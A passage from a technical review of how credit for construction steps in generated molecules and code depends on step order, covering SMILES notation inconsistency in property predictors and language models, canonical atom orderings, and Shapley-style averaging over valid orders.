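The totals can disagree because the network learns to predict hidden tokens from many sets of visible ones, and nothing forces these predictions to fit a single joint distribution.

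### Rankings of fragments and atoms in property predictors

Property predictors have no construction steps, but one that reads SMILES processes the atoms in the order a SMILES generator would write them. *Explainability Techniques for Chemical Language Models* (2023) argues that predictions and explanations should be the same for every notation of a molecule. It reports that the model MegaMolBART did not meet this standard, even though its training included randomized SMILES.

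Kang, Pyeon and Jung (2026), in *SAT*, measured how much the ranking of a molecule's fragments changes when only the notation changes. They compared several tokenizers, which are rules for cutting a SMILES string into the units a network reads. Every model used the same six-layer network, trained first on 9.9 million molecules and then on each property. They tested 100 molecules, each written in ten notations, across 13 property tasks.

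To explain a prediction, Kang's team divided the molecule into at most ten fragments and calculated each fragment's Shapley value, which is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of adding the fragments. When a set of fragments did not connect, they added up the predictions for its separate pieces, an idea borrowed from the Myerson value. Because the average includes every order, interactions between fragments cannot make it differ from one notation to another, so any change in the ranking must come from inconsistency.

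The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Smirk, a tokenizer that reads the string as given, scored 0.901. If there are no ties, about one pair of fragments in twenty switched order. A molecule with five fragments has ten pairs, so this would be an average of one reversed pair in every two comparisons.

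Four kinds of input gave the same rankings for all notations on all 13 tasks: single-atom tokens from canonical SMILES, Atom-in-SMILES (AIS), SAFE, and the study's own Structure-Aligned Tokenization (SAT). All four convert the molecule to a standard form first, so the network receives the same input for every notation. Smirk and two other tokenizers pass the notation on to the network. One of the other two cuts the original string into single atoms, and the second, SMILES Pair Encoding (SPE), merges common runs of tokens. Of these three, the paper states a tau only for Smirk.

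Changing how a molecule is drawn can move attributions much further. Guidotti and Puglioli (2026), in *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants*, studied models that make predictions from molecular graphs. They compared drawings that share an International Chemical Identifier (InChI), a standard code for a compound, but place a mobile hydrogen, a charge or a bond to a metal differently. The test did not concern atom order, because the predictions of such models usually don't depend on how the atoms are numbered.

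Guidotti and Puglioli took 10,000 pairs of such drawings and ranked the atoms by integrated gradients, a method that credits each input feature by following how the prediction responds as the features go from a baseline to their actual values. For predictions of activity against HIV, the median tau was 0.78 for a simpler network and 0.68 for a more elaborate one. In the worst tenth of pairs, tau was at most 0.47 for the simpler network and 0.35 for the other, and at 0.35 about a third of the atom pairs change order. For a clinical toxicity task, the medians were 0.96 and 0.95, respectively. The predicted probability of activity against HIV also varied between drawings, by over 30 percentage points for more than a tenth of the compounds.

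These figures probably overstate what a chemist would usually see, because the sample favoured compounds with the most alternative drawings. They also depend on which drawings count as the same compound under the InChI standard. Someone who treats two positions of a mobile hydrogen as different objects could reasonably expect different attributions. When the same networks used features derived from the InChI rules instead, the median tau was 1.00 on both tasks.

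Kenneth and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements inside a predictor. Their model, MolFormer, turns a SMILES string into an internal representation that other models can use to predict properties. They trained sparse autoencoders on this representation. These networks re-express a layer's activity as a few active features from a larger set, here 128 out of 3,072, and people can often tell what a single feature responds to. They then compared about 100,000 pairs of strings, each pair containing a canonical and a non-canonical string for the same molecule.

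The position-tracking features from the first section accounted for most of the large changes in the early layers. One of them became less active when the first token changed from a carbon to a nitrogen. From the sixth of the twelve layers onward, most of the strongly affected features did not track position, which suggests that the early disturbance spreads. One feature in the last layer responded more strongly to both non-canonical and corrupted strings, so it may respond to unfamiliar input in general. The study measured changes in representations, not attributions, so it offers a possible mechanism for the changes in ranking but does not estimate their size.

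### Agreement with measured effects

A ranking that never changes can still be wrong, so Kang's team separately tested whether the rankings were correct, using pairs of molecules that share a scaffold and differ in one substituent. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two substituents' credits with the measured difference in the property. The table shows the rank correlation between these two differences on three of the eight tasks. A value of 1 means the credits order the substitutions exactly as the measurements do.

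| Input | Same input for every notation | Lipophilicity | Solubility | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single atoms, original string | no | 0.699 | 0.714 | 0.284 |
| Single atoms, canonical string | yes | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.450 |
| SPE | no | 0.565 | 0.540 | 0.135 |
| Smirk | no | 0.698 | 0.594 | 0.269 |
| AIS | yes | 0.768 | 0.520 | 0.389 |
| SAFE | yes | 0.654 | 0.703 | 0.236 |
| SAT, standard pretraining | yes | 0.702 | 0.608 | 0.410 |
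| SAT, fragment pretraining | yes | 0.864 | 0.830 | 0.172 |

The first two rows use the same kind of token, and the canonical version did better on seven of the eight tasks. But the models also trained differently, since the first saw randomized strings half the time. Across tokenizers, consistency does not reliably predict accuracy. SAFE gave identical rankings for every notation, but its credits matched the measurements slightly less well than Smirk's on lipophilicity and clearance, the rate at which the body removes a drug.

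SAT did best on six of the eight tasks when its network was pretrained to predict the properties of partial molecules and the contributions of fragments, while the networks using other tokenizers were pretrained only to fill in hidden tokens. When the team instead pretrained the AIS network to predict properties of whole molecules, it did significantly better than SAT on four tasks and significantly worse on none. Performance therefore depends on what the network is pretrained to predict as well as on how the molecule is tokenized.

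An explanation can be consistent with a model's predictions and still fail because those predictions are wrong, as happened with clearance. SAT's credits closely followed the differences between the model's predictions, with a correlation of 0.906, but those predicted differences had a correlation of only 0.197 with the measured ones.

Kang's team also created a property with almost no interactions between fragments by giving each type of fragment a fixed weight and adding up the weights with a little noise. Each fragment has one correct credit, whatever the order. The correlation between the calculated and correct credits ranged from 0.474 for Smirk to 0.696 for SAT with fragment pretraining. The correlation also depended on how the experiment removed a fragment. For the same trained SAT model, it was 0.585 when a mask replaced the fragment's atoms and 0.735 with a variant of the removal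 method used in training. A substantial error can therefore remain even when neither interaction nor notation causes it.

The comparison with measurements is limited to substituents that match the study's fragment boundaries. Most pairs contain at least one molecule from the training data, and only 5 to 54 pairs per task consist of two test molecules.

### Language models and rewritten molecules

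General-purpose language models can also give different answers when the same molecule is written as a different SMILES string. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, marked two atoms in each of 54 molecules and asked for the number of bonds on the shortest path between them. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 48 correctly with canonical SMILES but only 30 with randomized SMILES. The canonical strings always started at one of the marked atoms, so the model could often infer the distance from the other atom's position in the string.

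In other tests, the size of the effect depended on the task and the model. The same model named 29 of 100 molecules correctly from canonical strings and 28 from randomized ones, and it predicted reaction products slightly better from randomized strings. DeepSeek-R1 named 30 molecules correctly from canonical strings but only 10 from randomized ones. All of these models date from 2025.

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open-weight models on features that software can calculate exactly from a molecular graph. The ten best models all became less accurate at counting and locating features when the team randomized the molecules' strings. Accuracy also fell when the team changed only the digits that mark ring bonds, for example from `C1CCCCC1` to `C2CCCCC2`. This change keeps the atoms in the same order, so some of the models' sensitivity is to the notation rather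 than the order.

*Cloudra* (2026), a paper on automated exploration of reaction mechanisms, describes a smaller test in which a language model judged whether two strings represented the same molecule. Rewriting the strings in an equivalent form changed its judgement in 4 of 32 comparisons. Reversing the order of the two answer options, which has nothing to do with chemistry, changed it in 6 of 32. The difference means little with so few comparisons, but a researcher who reports only the effect of rewriting could easily mistake general instability for trouble with molecular notation.

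In all three of these studies the model mainly reads molecules, but *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) includes a task in which models write a molecule that matches a description. For the same model and setting, the rates of exact matches with canonical and randomized SMILES never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. However, no model exceeded 8 percent with either, which left little room for a difference to appear. All these tests score answers, so they show that models are inconsistent but not how far credit for a given atom would move.

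### The missing measurement in molecule and code generators

No published study appears to have had one trained molecule generator build the same molecule in several valid orders and compared the credit a given step receives in each. The studies of code generators described earlier only compare how well models perform under different orders. The LLaDA experiment follows a text generator step by step, but it reports how unevenly the log-probability is spread across steps, not how much any one token's share changes with the order.

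The checksum experiments by Gritsaev and colleagues come close to measuring how far attributions move, but they record only whether training succeeds. Besides the two orders described earlier, the team tried fixed orders drawn at random, and two of ten runs converged within 100,000 iterations. A GFlowNet that spread its probability evenly over all ways to undo a step did not converge in any of ten runs.

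These results make a direct measurement harder to design. If each order had its own model, differences in credit could come from how well each model had learned. A single model that handles many orders avoids this problem, but in this test such a model was the hardest to train. Gritsaev's team got four of five runs to converge by letting the model learn its own order, but a model that has settled on one order may have unreliable probabilities for the others.

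For GFlowNets, at least, the check for inconsistency is straightforward. Taking logarithms of the path condition in the first section gives

$$\log P_F(\tau) - \log P_B(\tau \mid x) = \log R(x) - \log Z.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the finished object, so a researcher could replay several orders for one molecule and compare the left-hand sides. Any variation would be inconsistency. If there were none, the remaining differences in step credit would come from interactions and from the model's preference for some orders over others. Gritsaev's team already trained with a loss equal to the squared gap between the two sides, so GFlowNet training routinely calculates the quantities needed for this check.

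## Whether a canonical order makes step credit meaningful

Even with a perfectly consistent model, someone has to choose an order before calculating step credit, and the credit can depend on that choice. An argument from arbitrariness concludes that such credit cannot explain the finished object:

1. A finished object's property does not depend on the order of the steps that built it.
2. An explanation of the property should not vary with something the property does not depend on.
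3. Step credit varies with the order of the steps.

So step credit does not explain the property.

A molecule's solubility doesn't depend on the order in which the molecule was built, and neither does whether a function passes its tests. But some scores that look like properties of the object do vary with the order. A predictor that takes SMILES strings as input may give different solubilities for `CCO` and `OCC`, which both represent ethanol, and two paths through a GFlowNet to the same molecule can have different log-probabilities. These scores describe a string or a path, so they are poor candidates for an object-level explanation.

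If each part adds a fixed amount whatever other parts are present, every order gives the same step credit and the argument does not apply. This is rarely safe to assume for a molecule's binding strength, because the effect of one chemical group often depends on the others.

That leaves the claim about explanations. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, defend a version of it for models whose output stays the same under some transformation of the input, such as renumbering the nodes of a graph. They argue that a faithful explanation must respect the same symmetry. If $e(x)$ assigns a score to each part of the input $x$, and $g$ is the transformation, then

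$$e(g \cdot x) = g \cdot e(x),$$

so each score should move with its part. For example, if a heart recording shifts in time and the model's diagnosis stays the same, the stretch that the explanation highlights should shift by the same amount. Common methods can fail this test. In one of their examples, a model gave an image of a T-shirt and a transformed copy exactly the same probability, but the method Gradient Shap highlighted different areas. By the same reasoning, the oxygen in ethanol should keep its credit wherever its step comes in the order.

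### Credit relative to a baseline

The best objection to this reasoning is that all credit is relative to a reference point, and an order merely supplies one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a prediction among the features of an input, and conclude that every such method needs a reference point and that none is free of assumptions. If a method gives different credit when the reference point changes, it is being used to answer a different question.

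Each construction step's marginal contribution is measured against the state just before it. In the scaffold example, B gets a credit of 1 when added to the bare scaffold and 4 when added to a scaffold that already carries C. Both numbers are correct. Attaching B to AC raises the score by 4 however the molecule was built, because the increase is the difference between the scores of AC with and without B.

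The objection therefore refutes the conclusion that marginal contributions explain nothing about the object, but only by making the baseline part of the explanation. "B contributes 4" is incomplete without "to a scaffold that already carries C", and anyone who reports the number needs a reason for choosing that comparison.

Researchers who use baselines elsewhere look for reasons to choose a particular one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares an older man first with the general population and then with other older men. Age can account for much of the difference in the first comparison but little in the second, and a doctor might want either answer. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a model classifies a tissue slide as containing a tumour, and takes its baseline from slides without tumours. It rejects a baseline of all zeros because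 the zeros might have an unintended meaning for the model, and it rejects the dataset average because that often favours the more common class. *FRInGe* (2026) uses the point where the model's prediction is most uncertain as its baseline.

A chemist can have an equally good reason for choosing the baseline for one step. If a laboratory already has AC and wants to know whether to add B, the relevant credit is 4. But a construction order sets the baseline for every step, and a reason for one baseline seldom justifies the others. If the chemist instead wants to know what each substituent adds to the bare scaffold, the answer is 1 for B and 1 for C. No construction order gives both numbers, because the second substituent is always added to a scaffold that already carries the first. A well-chosen starting point, like the one *FRInGe* uses, would not help, because it sets only the value of the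 empty state.

### How software chooses a canonical order

A canonical order gives each step exactly one credit, but whether it also gives a reason for the baselines depends on how software computes the order.

To write a canonical SMILES string, software first gives every atom a number that doesn't depend on how the user entered the molecule. It then walks the molecule depth-first according to those numbers. *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* (O'Boyle, 2012) takes the numbers from the InChI software and applies two main rules. The walk starts at the atom with the lowest number, and at each branch it follows double and triple bonds first, then lower-numbered atoms before higher-numbered ones.

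For ethanol entered as `OCC`, the end carbon gets 1, the middle carbon 2 and the oxygen 3, so the result is `CCO`. The molecule `ClCC(=O)Br` shows both rules. The carbon next to the chlorine gets the lowest number, so the walk starts there rather than at an end of the molecule. It moves to the other carbon, which has a lower number than the chlorine. It then visits the oxygen before the lower-numbered bromine because the oxygen has a double bond. The result is `C(C(=O)Br)Cl`. O'Boyle favours double bonds to make it less likely that a ring has to be cut at one, a reason based on notation rather than any property of the molecule.

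The numbering can proceed breadth-first, visiting all the neighbours of one atom before moving on to their neighbours. *Canonical Coding Algorithm* describes such a method for Open Babel, a widely used chemistry toolkit. The software sorts atoms into classes by features such as element, charge and number of neighbours. It then numbers outward from a starting atom at an end of the molecule, in order of class. If several neighbours belong to the same class, it generally tries every arrangement of them. It turns each complete numbering into a list of numbers that describes the molecule, and keeps the numbering with the greatest list. Keeping the smallest would identify molecules just as well. The documentation says that another such choice makes no real difference, provided the software always chooses the same way.

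GraphRNN, an early graph generator, uses breadth-first orders to limit the number of orders for each graph, according to *Overcoming Order in Autoregressive Graph Generation* (Cohen-Karlik, Rozenberg and Freedman, 2024). A breadth-first rule alone doesn't select a single order, because it doesn't specify where to start or how to break ties. It also conflicts with the depth-first rule. Of the six orders for chloromethyl ethyl ether that start at the oxygen, two are breadth-first and two others are depth-first, so the two rules can give the same step different baselines.

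### What a canonical order secures

A canonical order has limited benefits. It makes results reproducible, and it gives a model the same input however a user writes the molecule, as in Kang's study. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) describes this as a one-to-one match between molecular graphs and strings.

O'Boyle tested the match by writing each of about 1.14 million compounds in ten random atom orders and checking whether all ten led to the same string. The method failed for 0.21 percent of the compounds, mostly because two programs disagreed about the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement. Schneider, Sayle and Landrum (2015) developed the ordering used in RDKit, another widely used toolkit. In *Get Your Atoms in Order*, they report that it was robust in similar tests on 1.45 million compounds.

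Reproducibility also depends on using the same software and version. O'Boyle found that toolkits had each developed a different canonical form. RDKit's *Backwards incompatible changes* warns that the canonical ranking of atoms in the 2022.09 release can differ from that in earlier versions. The notes for a 2026 release, by Landrum, Tosco and colleagues (2026), in *rdkit/rdkit*, report fixes for a significant number of known problems with canonical SMILES. A researcher who calculates step credit in RDKit's canonical order could therefore get a different explanation after a software update, even though the molecule and its solubility have not changed.

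### Two analogues that start at different atoms

Chemists often compare close analogues to learn what a shared part does, and here a canonical order can mislead even if the software never changes. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2018), in *Junction Tree Variational Autoencoder for Molecular Graph Generation*, published RDKit's canonical strings for two almost identical molecules:

```
first molecule:   Cc1cn2c(CN(C)C(=O)c3ccc(F)cc3C)c(C)nc2s1
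second molecule:  Cc1cc(F)ccc1C(=O)N(C)Cc1c(C)nc2scc(C)n12
```

Both molecules have 23 heavy atoms, and they differ only in the position of one methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens), which is next to the sulfur in the first and next to a nitrogen in the second. Turning one string into the other still takes 22 edits, about half the length of the string.

The first string starts at the methyl group that moves. The second starts at the opposite end of the molecule, and that group is its twenty-second atom. Both molecules contain the same ring of six carbons with a fluorine and a methyl group attached. These eight atoms are numbers 11 to 18 in the first string and 1 to 8 in the second. The carbonyl group next to the ring, a carbon with a double bond to oxygen, is atoms 9 and 10 in both, so it comes before the ring group in the first string and after it in the second.

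Suppose that the ring group adds 1 to a score once it is complete, that the carbonyl also adds 1, and that having both adds another 3. Nothing else affects the score, which is 5 for both molecules. Adding up the credit of the steps in each group gives:

| | First molecule | Second molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of the ring group | 4 | 1 |
| Credit of the carbonyl | 1 | 4 |
| All other steps | 0 | 0 |

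The two groups contribute in the same way in both molecules, and the credits differ only because the canonical starting point has changed. A chemist who compared these credits might wrongly conclude that moving a distant methyl group had made the ring group much less important.

A convention designed for the comparison would work better. The chemist could start both molecules at the carbonyl and add the ring group next, which would give the ring group a credit of 4 in both. Unlike the general-purpose canonical order, this order is chosen to measure what the ring group adds once the carbonyl is in place.

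### Small changes and sudden jumps

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for objects made of points in space, no convention can always give similar objects similar orders. A canonicalization, in their sense, selects one standard version from all the versions of an object that differ only by a symmetry, here the numbering of the points. It is continuous if a small enough movement of the points causes only a small change in the standard version.

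Points on a line can be canonicalized continuously by sorting them from left to right. Points in a plane can be sorted by horizontal position, with vertical position breaking ties, but then a tiny sideways movement can swap two points if one is almost directly above the other. If a model receives credit for placing points in this order, and the swapped points are adjacent in it, the credit for each jumps by the size of their interaction, however small the movement.

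Other rules have the same problem whenever there are at least two points and two dimensions. The theorem also covers rules that select several orders for each arrangement and average over them with equal weight. For the average to always change smoothly, the selected set must stay the same while the points move without colliding, because a finite set of orders can only change by a jump. In a plane, any two points can trade places by moving around each other, so exchanging them must leave the set unchanged. The set must therefore contain all $n!$ orders of the $n$ points. On a line, two points can't trade places without colliding, which is why sorting works there.

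Weighting several orders unequally can avoid the sudden jumps that a single sorted order produces. Dym and colleagues sort the points along several directions and give each order a weight that shrinks to zero as two points come close to swapping places in it. For $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions, $n(d-1)$ directions are enough, or 100 directions for 100 points in a plane. In a test on handwritten digits turned into 100 points each, a network that used one sorted order classified 85.6 percent correctly, while networks that averaged over 25 orders sampled from two weighted schemes reached 88.4 and 88.7 percent. The test shows that sudden jumps can harm a model's predictions, but it did not measure how much they change credit.

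The theorem concerns points with coordinates, so it applies to generators that place atoms in space but not directly to SMILES strings or syntax trees, which can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Rethinking the Power of Graph Canonization in Graph Representation Learning with Stability* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem for graphs. Practical software gives each node its own number by singling out one of several equivalent nodes, working out what this implies for the rest, and repeating until no ties remain. Changing one node's type may lead the software to single out different nodes, which can change the numbers throughout the graph. In one of the paper's examples, changing one node's type completely changes the numbers in two triangles that are otherwise untouched.

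They define a network as stable if the difference between its outputs for two graphs is at most a constant times the difference between the graphs. They prove that networks of a common type lose this stability when given canonical numbers of this kind as input. The numbers still improved predictions on many benchmarks, because they help a network tell graphs apart.

To restore stability, Dong and colleagues propose a numbering that agrees on every part that two graphs in a dataset have in common. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It is easy in special cases such as networks in which each gene appears at most once, because the genes can be listed alphabetically. This doesn't work for most molecules, because they contain many carbon atoms with the same label. The learned ordering proposed by Bu and colleagues similarly gives each component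 of a graph a position on a line, and that position depends only on the component itself.

Even with a numbering of this kind, a component's baseline can differ between objects. Suppose one network contains genes A and C, and another contains A, B and C. In alphabetical order, C is added to A alone in the first network and to A and B in the second. If B and C interact, C can get different credit in the two networks.

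### Training a model to ignore the order

Another approach is to let the order vary and train the model to be insensitive to it, most simply by using randomized SMILES. *Molecular representations in AI-driven drug discovery* explains that software produces these strings by choosing a random starting atom and walking the molecule depth-first as usual. A property predictor is trained on both `CCO` and `OCC` with the same measured solubility, so predicting different values for them increases its training error. This encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it, as the earlier results for MegaMolBART showed.

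Orderless regularization, the method of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues, adds a direct penalty for inconsistency. It applies to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary of it. During training, the method takes two depth-first sequences, $a$ and $b$, that cover the same partial graph and end at the same node. It penalizes the average squared difference between the network's outputs after the two sequences, $f(a)$ and $f(b)$:

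$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(a) - f(b)|^2.$$

The strings `C(F)(O)C` and `C(O)(F)C` describe the same partial molecule and end at the same carbon, so the network should make the same prediction about what comes next.

Finding such pairs is hard in general, so the team looks for a bond whose removal splits the molecule in two, then varies the order of the atoms on one side of it. More than 99.5 percent of the molecules in the ZINC dataset have such a bond. In one test, the penalty reduced a network's average error from 2.24 to 1.32 and raised its accuracy from 18 to 28 percent. The method also helped generate small molecules when training data was limited.

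The penalty only compares sequences that end at the same node. It never compares the methanol prefixes `OC` and `C(O)`, because the first ends at the carbon and the second at the oxygen. A network can therefore have zero penalty and still give methanol two values.

Even if training succeeds completely and every partial object has one value, whatever order the builder followed, interactions still move credit between steps, because the swap result then applies. In the scaffold example, B would get 1 in one order and 4 in the other. The network could avoid this only by giving each part a fixed worth. If it still valued A, AB and AC correctly, it would then predict 3 for ABC instead of 6.

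Better training can make credit more dependent on the order. In the earlier example of two correlated bits, the left bit's credit under the inconsistent model differed by only 0.26 between the two orders. With the correct probabilities, it would differ by a full bit, because the model would have learned how strongly the two bits depend on each other.

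## Averaging credit over all valid orders

In the scaffold example, each of the two construction orders gives a credit of 1 to one substituent, B or C, and 4 to the other. Averaging over both orders gives each substituent 2.5 and leaves the scaffold A with 1. The credits still sum to 6, and nobody has to choose between the orders. Budhathoki and colleagues divided credit among causes in the same way, using a formula from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might share it.

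### The Shapley value

The formula comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Game theorists call the contributors players and any group of them a coalition. For a generated object, the players are the construction steps, and a coalition is a set of steps that a builder might already have taken. Suppose for now that the steps can come in any order and that the empty state has a value of 0. The *Shapley value* of step $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ steps:

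$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[v(S_{\sigma,i}+i) - v(S_{\sigma,i})\right],$$

where $S_{\sigma,i}$ is the set of steps that come before $i$ in the order $\sigma$.

Many orders repeat the same comparison. If $S$ contains $|S|$ steps, they can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining steps can follow in $(n-1-|S|)!$ orders. Grouping the orders by $S$ gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\left[v(S+i) - v(S)\right].$$

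This sum has only $2^{n-1}$ terms. An object with ten parts requires 512 comparisons for each part, while there are about 3.6 million orders.

*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) illustrates the average with a classic example. One player has a left-hand glove and two others have a right-hand glove each. A pair sells for 1 and an unpaired glove for nothing. The left glove comes first in two of the six orders and adds nothing. It completes a pair in the other four, so its owner gets 2/3. The other two players get 1/6 each.

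Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits sum to the value of the finished object.
- Null player: a step that never changes the value gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two steps that always have the same effect get the same credit.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.

Credit in one fixed order meets three of the four conditions. The marginal contributions sum to the total, a step that never changes the value gets 0, and the credit for a weighted sum of scores is the same weighted sum of the credits for each score. Only symmetry fails, because B and C have the same effects in the scaffold example but get different credit.

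The axioms determine how to divide the value once every state has one, but they don't help decide what value to assign a molecule with missing parts. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) points out that several explanation methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice, even when the axioms are supposed to define a single method.

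### Random-order values

In 1988 Weber worked out what remains possible without symmetry. Weber's theorem keeps the other three axioms and adds monotonicity: if adding a step never lowers the value of any state, no step gets negative credit. According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), a rule meets these four conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\psi_i = \sum_{\sigma} p(\sigma)\left[v(S_{\sigma,i}+i) - v(S_{\sigma,i})\right]$$

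for some order distribution $p$, which gives each order a probability. Such a rule is called a *random-order value*. Equal probabilities for all orders give the Shapley value. A probability of 1 for a single order gives the credit in that order.

A canonical order therefore satisfies Weber's axioms, as an average does. The case for averaging has to rest on symmetry or some other reason to spread probability over several orders. In the scaffold example, treating B and C alike requires only that the orders A, B, C and A, C, B be equally probable.

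### Averaging over linear extensions

The ordinary Shapley value includes orders that the construction rules forbid. In the scaffold example, it needs values for B alone, C alone, and B and C together without a scaffold. If all three values are 0, A gets 3 and each substituent gets 1.5. If B and C together instead have a value of 3, all three parts get 2. The credit for the finished molecule therefore depends on the value of B and C together, which the builder can never make without a scaffold.

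Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, avoided such states by averaging over linear extensions only. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of linear extensions, the *precedence Shapley value* is

$$\phi_i^{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\sigma \in \mathcal{L}}\left[v(S_{\sigma,i}+i) - v(S_{\sigma,i})\right].$$

Without precedence constraints, every order is a linear extension and the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value. When scaffold A must come first, only two orders remain, and the credits are 1 for A and 2.5 for each substituent.

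A second way to write the same average shows which parts of the score each step gets. Suppose a score is 1 once every step in a set $T$ has happened and 0 before that. In each order, the last member of $T$ gets the whole 1. The average credit of a step $i$ in $T$ is therefore the fraction of linear extensions in which $i$ comes after all the other members of $T$. This fraction is called the *hierarchical strength* of $i$ in $T$, written $h_T(i)$.

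Any score is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing scores of this kind. The weight of a set $T$ is its *dividend*, the part of its value that smaller states inside it don't already account for:

$$\Delta(T) = v(T) - \sum_{H \subset T}\Delta(H).$$

The sum runs over the non-empty states that the builder can reach. Linearity then gives

$$\phi_i^{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{T \ni i} h_T(i)\,\Delta(T).$$

For the scaffold example, with A first, the pieces are:

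| State | Value | Dividend | Who gets the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | A |
| A, B | 2 | 1 | B |
| A, C | 2 | 1 | C |
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | B and C, half each |

B gets 1 for what it adds to the scaffold alone, plus half of the interaction of 3 between the two substituents.

Faigle and Kern proved that their value is the only one that satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and a hierarchical strength axiom, which requires the members of $T$ to share the credit for an all-or-nothing score in proportion to their hierarchical strengths. According to *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022), the value is no longer unique if symmetry, a weaker condition, replaces the hierarchical strength axiom. The uniqueness therefore depends on an axiom that already gives every linear extension equal weight. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015), in *Power Measures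 and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*, object that Faigle and Kern give no reason for using hierarchical strength instead of some other measure. Anyone who wants to give some valid orders more weight than others can reject the hierarchical strength axiom and keep the other three.

### Growth from any starting point

Now suppose that the builder may start with any of the three fragments, as long as the partial molecule stays connected. B and C each bond to A but not to each other, so four orders are valid. If B and C are each worth 0 on their own, the credits are:

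| Order | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The scaffold gains half a point because in two of the orders it comes second and gets the whole value of the pair it completes. Allowing more starting points changed the average, even though the molecule and the values of all the earlier states stayed the same.

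No set of precedence constraints produces these four orders, for the same reason as with ethanol. Game theorists have studied several more general structures, and *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (Grabisch, 2009) surveys how they relate. Each structure is a collection of states that a builder can reach.

Under precedence constraints, a builder can reach a set of steps exactly when the set contains every prerequisite of each step in it. The union and intersection of two such sets are also reachable. Syntax trees built from the top down have precedence constraints of this kind.

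Growth from a fixed atom is different if the molecule contains a ring, because the intersection of two reachable sets may not be reachable. In a ring of four atoms, numbered in order, a builder who starts at atom 1 can reach the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 3}. Their intersection, {1, 3}, is unreachable because atoms 1 and 3 are on opposite sides of the ring and aren't connected. The union of two reachable sets is still reachable, because both contain the starting atom. The reachable sets form an *antimatroid*, a collection that contains the empty set and the union of any two of its members, and in which every non-empty set has an element whose removal leaves another set in the collection. The last condition ensures that a builder can reach every state by adding one part at a time.

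If building can start anywhere, even the union of two states may not be a state. The end carbon and the oxygen of ethanol are both possible first states, but together they aren't connected. The connected parts of a molecule form an *augmenting system*, which requires the union of two states to be a state only if they overlap. It also requires that if one state lies inside another, adding some part of the larger state to the smaller one gives another state. As Grabisch explains, an augmenting system is an antimatroid exactly when it contains the union of any two of its states.

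Averaging still works in all three structures because every route from the empty state to the finished object adds one part at a time, so each part has one marginal contribution on each route. Theorems about augmenting systems don't apply to SMILES strings written depth-first, because some states can't be reached from smaller states they contain. For example, a depth-first writer that starts at the oxygen of chloromethyl ethyl ether can reach a state with the oxygen, one complete arm and the first atom of the other. It can also reach the state with only the oxygen and that first atom, but it can't go from there to the larger state because it must finish the arm it has begun. One can still average over the depth-first orders, since Weber's formula allows any probability distribution over orders.

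The average depends only on how often the orders use each step from one state to the next. In the four-order example, half the orders go from the empty state to A, a quarter to B and a quarter to C. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* (Algaba, Rémila and Solal, 2024) studies rules of this kind for games in which only some coalitions can form, and shows that efficiency, linearity and a version of the null player axiom lead to weighted sums of marginal contributions whose weights form a flow. One unit leaves the empty state, and as much enters each intermediate state as leaves it. Two order distributions with the same flow give the same credit, even if they favour different complete orders.

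Averaging with equal weights isn't the only order-invariant rule for a restricted set of states. For each part, Stern and Tettenhorst find the function on the states whose changes best fit, by least squares, that part's marginal contributions on its own steps and zero on all other steps. The function's value at the finished object is the part's credit. If every order is allowed, this gives the Shapley value. When some states are missing, the method still satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and a suitable form of symmetry, but it can differ from the average over orders. In the glove game, if one owner of a right glove refuses to come first, the average over the four remaining orders is 1/2 for the left glove and 1/4 for each right glove. The least-squares method gives 1/2 to the left glove, 3/10 to the owner who refuses to come first and 1/5 to the other owner of a right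 glove. In the scaffold example with a free start, it gives A 1.6 and each substituent 2.2. These numbers are close to the averages but not equal to them, so the familiar axioms no longer determine a single answer.

### Prerequisites that get no credit

Suppose a molecule binds to its target only if it has both a scaffold and one substituent. The score is 1 with both parts and 0 otherwise. If the scaffold must come first, there is only one valid order, so the substituent gets 1 and the scaffold gets 0. Giving the scaffold 0 looks wrong, because removing either part would destroy the binding. The ordinary Shapley value gives each part 1/2.

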